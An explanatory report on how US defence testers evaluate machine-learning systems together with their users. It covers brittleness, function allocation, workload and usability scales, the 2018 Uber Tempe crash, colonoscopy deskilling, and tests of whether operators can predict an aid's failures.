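# Testing human-system integration, calibrated trust, emergent behaviour, human-machine teaming and responsible AI adherence in machine-learning systems

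## What test and evaluation is, and why learned systems strain it

Test and evaluation means testing a system to collect evidence, then judging from that evidence whether the system is fit for its use. Armed forces do it before they field an aircraft, and software firms do some of it every day. It is harder for ML-enabled systems, in which a model learned from data performs at least one function. Such a model can score well when tested alone but still fail in use, because people follow it when it is wrong or reject it when it is right. Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from the United States Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War.

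Military testing comes in two kinds, developmental and operational, as described in the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a chapter written for the Department of the Air Force. In developmental testing, which runs during design, engineers test components, then subsystems, then the integrated product, to find faults and check that the contractor has met the specification. Operational testing measures whether typical users can accomplish the mission with the product under conditions as close to combat as testers can arrange. For aircraft, the two have traditionally been separate phases, and a system that fails operational testing goes back to developmental testing.

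The work follows a test strategy, which in the Air Force is a master plan containing performance thresholds, evaluation criteria and the points at which somebody must decide whether to continue. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), written for government test teams, adds a table that matches each coming decision to the data it will need. Most readers of the results therefore have a decision to make. The programme manager may have to order a redesign, officials must decide whether to approve production, and safety authorities must give clearance before service members take part in an operational test. *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024), a briefing by the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), also lists commanders, regulators, taxpayers and allies among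 those who need grounds for confidence.

A hypothetical aid labels vehicles in drone video as military or civilian, and an analyst accepts or rejects each label. The aid is right on 90% of clips over open ground and 60% of clips over woodland. Woodland makes up a third of the clips, so overall accuracy is 80%. Maven, a military project begun in 2017, is a real and much larger system of a similar kind. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by GAO, which audits for Congress, Maven detects and identifies objects in imagery and video and directs analysts to unusual activity.

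### Why a few test points used to be enough

No test programme can try every condition a system will meet. Testers pick the factors they expect to matter, set each at a few values, run a selection of the combinations and estimate what happens in between. Statisticians call this design of experiments. Suppose a gun misses by 20 metres on average at a range of 10 kilometres, and by 30 metres at 20 kilometres. A tester will estimate an average miss of about 25 metres at 15 kilometres without firing at that range, and will use the scatter of the shots already fired to work out how far off that estimate could be.

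The estimate assumes that performance changes continuously between the tested points and that the scatter at those points limits the error elsewhere. Physics makes both assumptions reasonable for most hardware, and engineers tend to know in advance where they fail. The Department of Defense gives two examples in its guidebook. The behaviour of aircraft and shells changes abruptly near the speed of sound, and two-way voice communication gets sharply worse as the delay approaches 200 milliseconds. Testers who know this place extra test points near those values.

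Some learned models are brittle, meaning that a very small change in the input can flip the output. The video aid might label a lorry as military in one clip and civilian in the next, when the only difference is a little haze or slightly different video compression. Testers would usually repeat a failed test, but brittleness makes the repeat unreliable because nobody can recreate the second clip pixel for pixel.

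Where a system fails matters as much as how suddenly it fails. An aircraft has problems mostly at the edges of its envelope, the range of conditions in which it performs acceptably. A learned model can fail at scattered points in the middle of that range, and usually no theory predicts where. A model tested at low, medium and high altitude, in morning and midday light, could pass at all six points and still fail under conditions between them. For these reasons, the Department of Defense warns that design of experiments tends to make ML-enabled systems look more predictable than they are and to miss their worst behaviour.

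It recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately. Classical design may still work for the average. For the worst case, testers search for failures, usually in simulation, and use the result of each trial to choose the next. In some cases they can also bound a model's largest error using formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about what software can and cannot do.

The department bases this warning on the nature of the models, gives no failure rates, and applies it to "many" models, not all. Even if a model is brittle, the share of clips it labels correctly is a fair estimate of its average accuracy, provided testers draw enough clips at random from the conditions the analyst will face. But with a brittle model, testers cannot use results from the conditions they tested to infer how it will perform in a particular condition they did not test, which is what commanders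 usually ask about.

### A system that will not hold still

The old sequence of phases also assumed that the system under test stayed the same. An aircraft design changes slowly and on paper, but developers retrain learned models on new data as conditions change. The National Academies treat it as certain that a fielded model will meet conditions absent from its training data. Each retrained model needs a fresh check under both the new conditions and the old ones. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), its procedures for operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, also requires testers to allow for the possibility that repeated training runs on the same inputs produce different models.

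Suppose the developers of the video aid retrain it on more woodland footage. Its accuracy rises from 60% to 75% over woodland but falls from 90% to 85% over open ground. Overall accuracy rises from 80% to about 82%, and the developers report an improvement. The analyst has spent months learning that the aid is dependable over open ground, but it now makes 50% more errors there, which the overall figure doesn't show.

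Performance can also drift without retraining. The Department of Defense mentions a dirty camera lens as one possible cause. The recommendation is therefore to monitor the system after fielding and to agree beforehand on the level of performance at which somebody must step in. The National Academies conclude that test processes that clearly separate developmental and operational phases served the Air Force well for some 70 years but fail when applied to AI. The department has moved in the same direction and now describes developmental testing as a continuum that runs through the life of the system.

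### Three levels of result

A test can measure the model alone, the whole system with its sensors, links and computers, or the system together with its users. The aid's 80% accuracy is a result for the model alone, on a stated mix of clips. In a region where woodland makes up two thirds of the footage, the same aid's accuracy falls to 70%, even though its code has not changed.

Other things change between model and system. Engineers may have to compress the model to fit the onboard computer, which can alter its behaviour. The developers may also have trained it towards the wrong target. The Department of Defense illustrates this with a hypothetical detector of chemical agents. If the contract rewards a high chance of catching an attack, training will penalise missed attacks heavily, and the detector will raise more false alarms. As an invented example, a detector that samples the air every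 ten minutes takes 144 samples a day, so a false-alarm rate of 2% would set it off about three times a day with no attack under way. The model would be excellent by the contract's measure, but a unit that had to put on protective suits three times a day for nothing would soon switch the detector off.

A fairly robust system can also contain a brittle model. In runtime assurance, a monitor watches the learned model and switches to a simpler, more dependable one whenever the learned model looks unreliable. But testers then have to check the monitor, the fallback and the switching, each of which can fail in its own way.

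Adding the users changes the result again. Suppose two analysts use the same aid, which chooses between two labels and is correct 80% of the time. When they reject a label, they choose the other one. The first analyst accepts every correct label and rejects half of the wrong ones, so 90% of the final decisions are correct. The second accepts every wrong label and rejects a quarter of the correct ones, so 60% are correct. According to the Department of Defense, if people with the expected knowledge and training cannot work with a model as intended, redesign will follow even if the model itself performs as desired.

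Sara Jordan and David Sparrow of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation, presented the guidebook to testers in June 2025. *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (Jordan and Sparrow, 2025) divides a model's trustworthiness into three parts: it dependably does what it is designed to do, it dependably avoids undesirable behaviour, and its intended users dependably use it correctly. By this standard, testing on stored clips alone cannot show that the video aid is trustworthy, because no analyst takes part in such a test.

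### Five areas beyond the model

The Department of Defense's guidebook of February 2025 names five areas in which testers should measure more than the model. It lists them in its discussion of the concept of employment, which describes who will use a system, for what, and how. For the video aid, or any system like it, these areas reduce to five questions.

- Human-system integration: can the users do their work with the system effectively, efficiently and safely?
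- Calibrated trust: does the users' trust rise and fall with the system's actual performance, so that the analyst trusts the aid less over woodland than over open ground?
- Emergent behaviour: what happens when the parts interact, people included, that no part shows alone?
- Human-machine teaming: do person and machine coordinate their actions well enough to reach the goal they share?
- Adherence to responsible AI policies: do the system and its use meet the laws, directives and principles that apply to them?

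The department's reason is that developers build a learned model in rounds, and each round can change how people ought to use it. Designers can use measurements in the five areas to check early whether the design and the intended use still fit each other, and so avoid expensive rework. For example, if a trial with a mock-up shows that one analyst cannot keep up with the labels from two drones, the team can redesign the screen or assign a second analyst. Either change will cost far more if the team discovers the problem in the operational test, after the department has settled the contract and the staffing.

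The department introduces these areas with "such as", so they are examples rather than a full list, and they overlap. Its summary of earlier guidance places trust and emergence under human-system integration, among thirteen human-factors concepts. Comparing test reports therefore requires checking what the testers measured, rather than relying on the headings alone.

### Advice and rules

That earlier guidance is a set of four frameworks from the CDAO, the office that leads the department's work on AI. According to the May 2024 announcement (CDAO, 2024), one covers the model and its data, one the people who use it, one the integration of hardware and software, and one performance in realistic operations. In its briefing, the CDAO aims only to bring working testers with no background in machine learning to "an ~80-90% solution". The frameworks recommend starting some tests earlier than usual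 and continuing others after fielding.

Jordan and Sparrow distinguish instructions and manuals, which set requirements, from guidebooks, which explain how to meet them. The 2024 frameworks and the 2025 guidebook are therefore advice, while DoD Manual 5000.101, in force since 9 December 2024, is binding. It requires the Department of Defense's operational testers to evaluate the model as part of the whole system and together with its users, characterise emergent behaviour, and assess conformity with the department's ethical principles for AI. They must also keep a set of test data that the developers never see. The test strategy must specify how testers will evaluate human-machine teaming.

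The binding text covers all five areas to some extent, but calibrated trust the least. The manual requires testers to evaluate "the existence of confidence between the user and the DoD system", but an analyst can have plenty of confidence in a poor aid. The rules for developmental testing were even less complete. In June 2025, Jordan and Sparrow listed the instruction meant to govern it as a future document.

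It is less clear than it was how firmly the manual binds programmes. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation could always approve exceptions for programmes under that office's oversight. In January 2026 the department adopted a strategy that puts speed first. According to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, a commentary in War on the Rocks, the strategy created a board that can waive testing requirements not required by statute. The manual is a departmental issuance, so it seems the board could waive much of it.

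The Department of Defense's manual excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI, the kind that produces text or images on request, until test procedures mature. The guidebook describes generative AI briefly and leaves most guidance on testing it to later editions. Generative models are hard to test because people use them for tasks that nobody trained them to do. Testers must therefore find out which tasks a model is reliable for, as well as how well it does a given one. Jordan and Sparrow announced a second edition of the guidebook that would cover generative AI, but none appears to have come out by October 2026. The responsible office's web page, Department of War's *Developmental Test and Evaluation*, reported no new updates in 2026. The Department of Defense did publish a companion volume, *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), in September 2025,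 and the CDAO lists a separate responsible-AI toolkit for generative models from December 2024.

The military has started using generative models without waiting for the second edition. War on the Rocks reports that Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's generative model, through a Maven system to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury. The January strategy also requires the department to adopt the most advanced models within 30 days of their release. Testers would have to fit any trial with real users into those 30 days, and the 2024 manual has no procedure for this.

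## Human-system integration: dividing the work, workload, usability and training

Human-system integration means making sure that users can work well with a system. It is broader than both interface design, which determines what appears on the screen and how the controls respond, and ergonomics in the narrow sense of fitting equipment to the body. For the video aid, an interface designer would choose where the label appears beside the vehicle, and an ergonomist might set the height of the monitor. Human-system integration also covers whether one analyst can keep up with two drones, how long a new analyst needs to learn the aid's weaknesses, and who looks for the vehicles that the aid misses.

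The Department of Defense also wants testers to consider how factors that affect a system also affect its users, and vice versa. At night, for example, the drone's picture is darker, which may make the aid less accurate. The analyst is also more tired then, so the aid may mislabel the most objects when the analyst is least able to catch the errors. Testers who varied the light but used only rested analysts would miss the effect of fatigue.

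Testing with users is older than the current interest in AI. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2020) required developmental tests of business systems in which actual operators worked through whole tasks in a controlled setting. For AI, Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI* that users should take part throughout a system's life, and that testers must adapt traditional methods to systems that need continued monitoring after fielding.

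The guidebook groups the thirteen human-factors concepts of the CDAO's 2024 framework by what the user needs to do.

| The user needs to | Concepts |
|---|---|
| Understand the situation and the system | Mental models; boundary awareness (knowing the system's limits); situation awareness; objectivity of information; utility of information; interpretability of information; explainable AI (reasons for an output that the user can follow) |
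| Decide whether to use the system | Trust and reliance; emergence; workload |
| Act, by directing and monitoring the system | Function allocation; usability; training quality |

Four of the thirteen concern how an organisation arranges the work, and they come first here: function allocation, workload, usability and training quality.

### Three kinds of measurement

For most of these concepts the CDAO suggests some mix of behavioural tests, questionnaires and interviews, each of which leaves a gap. A log of behaviour might show that the analyst accepted a wrong label after two seconds, but not whether the analyst misread it, was interrupted or habitually accepts every label. A questionnaire records how the work felt, but people can feel comfortable while performing badly. In interviews people can explain their reasons, but they forget what they did, and some have a motive to hide it.

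Testers can close much of the gap by linking all three to the same person and the same outcome. Suppose two analysts each get 90% of final decisions right, but one rates the workload at 30 out of 100 and the other at 80. If the testers report only averages, they get 90% accuracy at a workload of 55, which sounds comfortable. If they keep each analyst's results together, they can ask the second analyst about her high rating. She explains that she replays every woodland clip three times, and the log confirms it. She will probably fall behind when a second drone arrives, while her colleague may cope. The testers now know what to vary in the next trial, though they have not proved that the replays caused the strain.

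### Function allocation

A function allocation is an explicit division of tasks, authority and responsibility between people and machine. The guidebook advises testers to require one from each programme as part of its assurance case, the structured argument that the system is acceptable for its use. A table is enough to start with, and for the video aid it might look like this:

| Task | Who acts | Who is responsible | Who is able |
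|---|---|---|---|
| Label each vehicle | Aid | Analyst | Aid over open ground, analyst over woodland |
| Accept or reject the label | Analyst | Analyst | Analyst, given time to view the clip |
| Find vehicles the aid has missed | Nobody | Analyst | Analyst, if watching the full video |
| Notice that accuracy has fallen | Nobody | Unit commander | Developers, who hold the records |

Problems arise in the rows where the three right-hand columns differ. The aid labels the vehicles but the analyst answers for the result, so the analyst has to check the labels. The programme planned and staffed that check. If the aid produces 120 labels an hour and each takes 20 seconds to review, the check takes 40 minutes. But in the third row, the analyst also answers for vehicles the aid never labelled, and can find them only by watching the whole video, which takes another 60 minutes for every hour of flight.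 The analyst then has 100 minutes of work in each hour, and the search for missed vehicles will probably be the task that lapses, because nothing on screen prompts anyone to do it. In the fourth row, the commander is responsible for noticing a decline that only the developers have the data to see.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted a Volvo with its own experimental driving software, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents.

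Uber required the operator to watch both the road and the software, keep her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake, take over in an emergency, and log unusual events on a tablet. The software drove, but she was responsible for preventing a collision.

The car's radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and at each switch it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although operators encountered them routinely and Uber's training covered them. The software recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers were worried about false alarms and had programmed a one-second pause before any hard braking, partly to let the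 operator take over. The car gave the operator no signal that the pause had begun. An alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, with the car still travelling at about 40 miles an hour.

The operator had looked down for five of the last six seconds before the crash. Her phone was streaming a television show at the bottom of the centre console, and she had looked towards that spot for 34% of the time the car was moving during the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's log shows no interaction then. If investigators had relied on her interview alone, they might have blamed the tablet for distracting her.

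Uber had also arranged for the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo expected the two sets of radar to interfere with each other, and the brakes could not rank commands from two systems. In simulations that Volvo later ran assuming ideal sensors, its braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. Before the actual collision, Volvo's braking was off and Uber's system relied on the operator to intervene, but she was looking at her phone.

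A staffing change created monitoring work that nobody had planned for. Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to log events. Uber then merged the two jobs, reasoning that the new tablet made logging simple enough, and this let it run more cars. But the second person had also helped watch the road and helped the first stay alert. After the merger, somebody needed to check that the lone operator was paying attention. Supervisors could do this using the inward-facing camera in every car, but they rarely looked at the recordings. NTSB investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash.

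The division of work may explain only part of the crash. NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. An attentive operator would have had between two and four seconds to start responding, probably enough to stop or at least slow the car. This operator had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and she chose to stream a show at the wheel. But NTSB regards long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people who supervise a machine that seldom fails become less attentive. Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule in the eleven months to February 2018, even though it checked infrequently. Testers have to predict what people in a given role will do, whoever is to blame, and by early 2018 Uber had evidence that some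 of its operators would not watch the road.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and installed a camera that alerted both the operator and a supervisor when the operator looked away for several seconds. It also kept the Volvo's braking on and removed the one-second pause. Uber made these changes at the same time, so later results could not show how much the new division of work contributed.

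A simulation can isolate the effect of how work is divided between a human and a model. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, modelled a vehicle crossing a minefield. A drone scans the road ahead, a human or an AI model judges whether the road is clear, and a human or the model chooses the route. The model is faster than the human, but its performance varies more with terrain. The researchers held technical performance constant and changed only who did what. In one arrangement the human and the model divided the images by terrain, in another the human had to approve the model's judgements, and in a third the human could veto a route. Both the arrangement and the environment made a statistically significant difference to the results, measured as travel time and mines hit. Enlarging the map without making the mines denser changed how well some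 arrangements did relative to others.

This study used a set of rules in place of human participants. The rule-based approver, for example, requires less confidence from the model after each correct decision and 20% more after the vehicle hits a mine. The result therefore shows that the division of work can matter when everything else stays the same, but it is little guide to how large the effect would be with real operators.

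Dividing the work by terrain would suit the video aid. Suppose the aid labels open ground without review and the analyst labels woodland without the aid, getting 85% of those clips right. Overall accuracy would be about 88%, against 80% for the aid alone, and the analyst would handle only a third of the clips. One in ten of the open-ground labels would still be wrong, and nobody would check them. A commander would have to accept responsibility for those errors before the test, because no analyst could reasonably accept it afterwards.

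### Workload: too much and too little

Workload is how much of a person's capacity a task takes up. Performance follows an inverted U as workload rises, because people with too little to do stop paying attention and people with too much to do skip steps and miss things. Designers usually intend automation to reduce overload, but it can easily leave people with too little to do. The NTSB reviewed earlier research and concluded that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and that they detect failures less well when they are rare.

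Better automation can therefore make the person a weaker safeguard, even though total errors fall. Suppose the aid produces 1,000 labels over ten hours. At 80% accuracy, 200 of them are wrong, and an alert analyst might catch 180, so 20 get through. At 99% accuracy, only 10 are wrong, but an analyst who has stopped looking closely might catch three, so about seven get through. The share of errors the analyst catches has fallen from 90% to 30%, and anyone who still relies on the 90% measured with the earlier version will overestimate how much protection the check provides.

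Testers can easily miss underload, because in a one-hour trial with a wrong label every few minutes, analysts stay alert by finding errors. The guidebook recommends measuring workload both in normal conditions and outside them, as far as safety allows. To catch underload, a test also needs long stretches with very few errors. Because users often become less engaged as a system takes over their tasks, the Department of Defense suggests evaluating the users as well as the system after fielding.

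The most widely used workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, the person rates six items from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance (where 0 is perfect and 100 is failure), effort and frustration. For each of the 15 possible pairs of items, the person then picks the one that contributed more to the workload. Each item's weight is the number of times the person picked it, from 0 to 5. The score is the sum of each rating times its weight, divided by 15.

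| Item | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Time pressure | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Frustration | 50 | 2 | 100 |
| Performance | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 15 | 990 |

The analyst in this invented example scores 990 / 15 = 66. Many testers skip the pairwise comparisons and average the six ratings, which here gives 50. Both versions are common, so anyone comparing two reports needs to know which one each team used. There is no accepted score for overload. The index works best for comparing two designs with the same people, such as one drone versus two.

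It also depends on memory and on what people are willing to admit. A low score is ambiguous because the analyst may have the work under control or may have stopped doing it. An operator who watched television while the car drove itself could truthfully have reported a low workload.

Secondary-task measures assess workload without a questionnaire. The analyst does the main job and also presses a button at every tone. If the response takes 0.4 seconds with one drone and 0.9 seconds with two, and missed tones rise from 2% to 20%, the second drone has used up most of the spare attention. However, the extra task adds to the workload and could be dangerous in a live operation. Testers can often measure something already part of the job instead, such as the time taken to answer a radio call. Secondary tasks do not reliably detect underload, because a bored analyst may answer every tone promptly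 and never look at the video. To detect underload, testers need to plant wrong labels and count how many the analyst catches.

### Usability

Usability is how well a tool fits a task. The Department of Defense divides it into utility, meaning whether the tool helps, and ease of use. The department advises testing the usability of each subsystem in detail during development, then of all the subsystems together in operational testing.

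The standard questionnaire is the System Usability Scale, which John Brooke devised in the 1980s. Users rate ten statements, on topics such as ease of use and needless complexity, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The scorer subtracts 1 from each answer to the odd-numbered statements, which are favourable, and subtracts each answer to the even-numbered statements, which are unfavourable, from 5. The scorer then adds the ten results and multiplies the sum by 2.5 to get a score between 0 and 100. A user who answers 4 to every favourable statement and 2 to every unfavourable one gets 3 points per statement, or 30 in total, which gives a score of 75. The score is not a percentage, and usability researchers commonly treat 68 as average.

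The scale suits tools that act only when someone uses them. Its statements concern the experience of operating a system, but a system that acts by itself may need little operating. Uber's operators started the driving software by pulling a knob and pressing a button, and they logged events with one or two taps. They might well have rated the software highly, though NTSB reports no such survey. None of the ten statements covers whether the system did what the user meant or whether the user could tell what it was about to do.

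For systems that carry out actions, the guidebook therefore recommends that testers assess whether those actions match the operator's intent. If the video aid could also steer the drone's camera, testers might tell the analyst to have it follow only vehicles leaving a compound, record how often it followed something else, and time each correction. Even for the simple aid, ease of use has a drawback, because a large "accept" button makes it quicker to accept every label, including the wrong ones. Analysts may like the button more because of that speed.

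### Training and loss of skill

The guidebook advises assessing training on representative service members, not on engineers, contractors or hand-picked "golden" crews. A crew that helped develop the aid already knows that it does badly over woodland. Testing with that crew would show what the aid can achieve, but not whether a two-day course teaches a new analyst about this weakness.

Good training can also fail to solve the problem. Uber's course lasted at least three weeks and included written and driving tests and a closed track with motorised dummies that stepped into the road. The NTSB ruled out the operator's lack of experience or knowledge as a factor in the crash. Afterwards, Uber added training modules on distraction, but it also added the camera and the second person.

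Skill can also decline if a machine does the work long enough. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor checks the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen during the procedure. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors who had got used to such a system performed without it.

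The study covered four Polish centres between September 2021 and March 2022. Reiss, in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*, reports that the centres introduced AI in late 2021 and then randomly assigned examinations to be done with or without it. The researchers compared only the unaided examinations, which covered 1,443 patients across the three months before the change and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the change and 22.4% afterwards. HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news site, gives the 95% confidence interval for this six-point drop as 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the true effect could be slight or very large.

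Patients' age and sex also affect how often doctors find adenomas. In the same analysis, the odds of finding one were 3.6 times as high in patients aged 60 or over as in younger patients, so a modest shift towards younger patients could have caused a drop by itself. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower after AI was introduced than before.

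Even so, the study cannot establish that AI caused the decline. It had no comparison group of doctors working without AI over the same months, so something else that changed that winter, such as busier clinics, could be responsible. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warns against concluding that AI alone was to blame. The researchers also point to the limits of an observational study in their media release, carried by Scimex. A study by Okumura and colleagues provides evidence on the other side. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes it as a reassuring sign that doctors go on learning while they use such systems.

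The doctors in Poland may also have been as capable as before but searched less carefully because they had got used to a machine that pointed things out. If so, "deskilling" is the wrong word. Three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose an ability, and Marcin Romańczyk, who led the work, told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him and that he suspected over-reliance. The distinction matters for training because practice without the aid would restore a lost skill, while a lapse of attention might disappear once doctors knew they were being measured.

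An organisation that fields the video aid could run a better study by testing its analysts without the aid, before introduction and every few months afterwards, on clips they had never seen. On the same dates, it would test a similar unit that never received the aid. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in unaided accuracy from 85% to 79%, at the usual 5% significance level, testers would need about 640 clips in each round. At 20 seconds a clip, that is roughly three and a half hours of viewing, which several analysts could share.

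### A working protocol from medicine

The United States Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a more settled procedure for testing with users than the defence guidance offers. It set this out in *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), whose recommendations do not bind manufacturers.

The manufacturer first lists the critical tasks, those in which a mistake or omission could seriously harm the patient or the user. It tries out early designs with small groups and fixes the problems they reveal. It then runs a validation test of the final design with at least 15 people from each distinct group of users. If nurses and patients both use an infusion pump, the test needs at least 15 of each. Participants get the same training as real users, then a break during which they may forget some of it. They then perform the critical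 tasks in realistic surroundings without help. Observers record every error, near miss and difficulty, ask questions to check knowledge that they cannot observe in use, and interview participants about what went wrong and why.

The FDA sets no pass rate. The manufacturer has to trace each error on a critical task to its cause and decide whether changing the design, instructions or training would reduce the risk. If it makes a significant change, it tests again. For the video aid, a critical task would be rejecting a "military" label on a civilian vehicle. Suppose three of 15 analysts accept such a label on a bus parked under trees. The developers would learn very little from the 80% score. In interviews, they might find that two of the three never noticed the small woodland warning in the corner of the screen, which they could then move.

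Fifteen participants are enough to find common problems but not rare ones. If a design flaw affects one user in ten, the chance that at least one of the 15 encounters it is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or 79%. For a flaw that affects one user in a hundred, the chance is only 14%. A test in which no participant makes an error therefore cannot show that the error is rare enough for a device with a million users.

The FDA has built on this method for AI devices. In 2021, it joined the British and Canadian regulators in publishing principles for machine learning in medical devices, one of which is to focus on how the human and the AI perform together rather than on the model alone. In January 2025, it issued draft guidance on AI-enabled device software that covers the user interface and labelling as well as the model's accuracy. Neither document removes the main weakness of the validation test for AI, which is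 that each participant usually attends only once. A decline like the one in Poland, if AI did cause it, would appear only in tests that continued for months after the hospital bought the system.

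## What operators know about the system: mental models, limits and situation awareness

In the Tempe crash, the operator was looking at her phone when the software failed; lack of knowledge was not a factor. Understanding a system is different from knowing what it is doing at a given moment, so testers have to measure the two separately.

A mental model is a user's idea of how a system behaves, which they use to predict what it will do. Boundary awareness is knowledge of the system's limits. Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and projecting what comes next. For example, an analyst with a good mental model of the video aid knows that it identifies vehicles by their outlines. An analyst with boundary awareness knows that it often fails over woodland, and one with situation awareness knows that the drone is over woodland now.

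A person can have any of these without the others. An engineer who built the aid may know how it processes an outline but never have seen its results over trees. An analyst may have learned from experience to doubt it over trees without knowing why it fails there. Both may fail to notice when the drone crosses the tree line, especially if the screen shows only a close-up of each vehicle.

The Department of Defense advises testers to assess what users' mental models contain and how well users can predict the system's behaviour from them. Interviews can reveal the content, but prediction needs a separate test because people can describe a system fluently and still predict it badly.

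### The prediction test

For the video aid, the test has five steps.

1. Testers collect clips that the developers did not use in training and the analyst has never seen, in the mix of terrain the analyst will face.
2. They run the aid on every clip and record whether each label was right.
3. They show the analyst each clip without the aid's label and ask whether the aid will get it right.
4. They give no feedback until the end, because the analyst would otherwise learn the aid's habits during the test.
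5. They compare the predictions with the record.

Hiding the label matters because the aid has only two possible labels. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022) points out that when a task has two possible answers and people can see the machine's answer, judging whether it is wrong amounts to doing the task. An analyst who saw "military" beside an obvious bus would predict an error without knowing anything about the aid.

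Suppose the test has 40 clips, 13 of them over woodland. The aid is right on 32 clips and fails on five over woodland and three over open ground. The analyst predicts failure on ten clips, all over woodland, and the aid does fail on five of them.

| | Aid was wrong | Aid was right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst predicted failure | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Analyst predicted success | 3 | 27 | 30 |
| Total | 8 | 32 | 40 |

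The analyst correctly predicts five of the aid's eight failures and 27 of its 32 successes, which is 32 of 40 clips, or 80%. Someone who had never seen the aid and always answered "it will be right" would also score 80%, but would catch none of the failures.

Testers should therefore report two rates instead of raw accuracy. The hit rate is the share of real failures that the analyst predicted, here 5/8, or 62.5%. The false-alarm rate is the share of the aid's successes that the analyst predicted would fail, here 5/32, or about 16%. Someone who always predicts success scores 0% on both, someone who always predicts failure scores 100% on both, and someone who picks ten clips at random averages 25% on both. Neither rate means much alone, because an analyst shows knowledge through a hit rate well above the false-alarm rate.

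Raw accuracy can even rank people in the wrong order. An analyst who predicts failure on all 13 woodland clips catches five failures, raises eight false alarms and scores 29 of 40, or 72.5%. This analyst knows the most useful single fact about the aid, yet scores below someone who knows nothing about it and always predicts success (80%). The problem grows as systems improve. With an aid that is right 95% of the time, an analyst with the same two rates as in the table would score about 83%, while someone who always predicted success would score 95%.

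The result in the table is unlikely to be luck, since random picking would catch five or more of the failures only about 1.5% of the time. But eight failures are too few to measure the hit rate well, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 31% to 86%. Testers can add difficult clips to get more failures, provided they report each terrain separately. This analyst caught all five woodland failures and none of the three over open ground, so a test with extra woodland would overstate the share of failures the analyst will catch on the job.

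Testers can also ask for a percentage instead of a yes or no. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues did this with language models in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024). Participants read a question and the model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. They tended to overestimate the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

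When people answer in percentages, testers can check separately whether they know the average error rate and whether they can tell which cases are errors. An analyst who answers "80%" for every clip has the video aid's average exactly right but cannot identify any of its failures.

*Who Should I Trust* (2023) describes another method, in which people work through selected examples and then write a rule for where the model fails. Testers can apply the rule to thousands of stored clips, which gives far more precise rates than 40 answers can. However, experienced analysts may recognise difficult clips by features they cannot put into words.

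### How well people learn a system's limits

Gagan Bansal and colleagues formally defined the idea of a limit in 2019, and *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems* (2024) quotes their definition. The error boundary of a model h is a function f: (x, h(x)) → {T, F} that returns "true" if the model's output h(x) is correct for the input x and "false" if not. Nobody can memorise that function for every possible clip, so users simplify it to something like "false over woodland".

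Some error boundaries are much easier to simplify than others. According to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), Bansal's team ran a study with 25 participants and identified three ways to improve users' mental models: removing irrelevant features from the task, making the model's errors less random and simplifying the error boundary. The video aid's weakness over woodland is fairly easy to learn. If a brittle model changes its label because of a little haze, training can do little to help an analyst predict the change. A low hit rate may therefore be caused by the system rather than by poor training, and testers should check this before they order more training.

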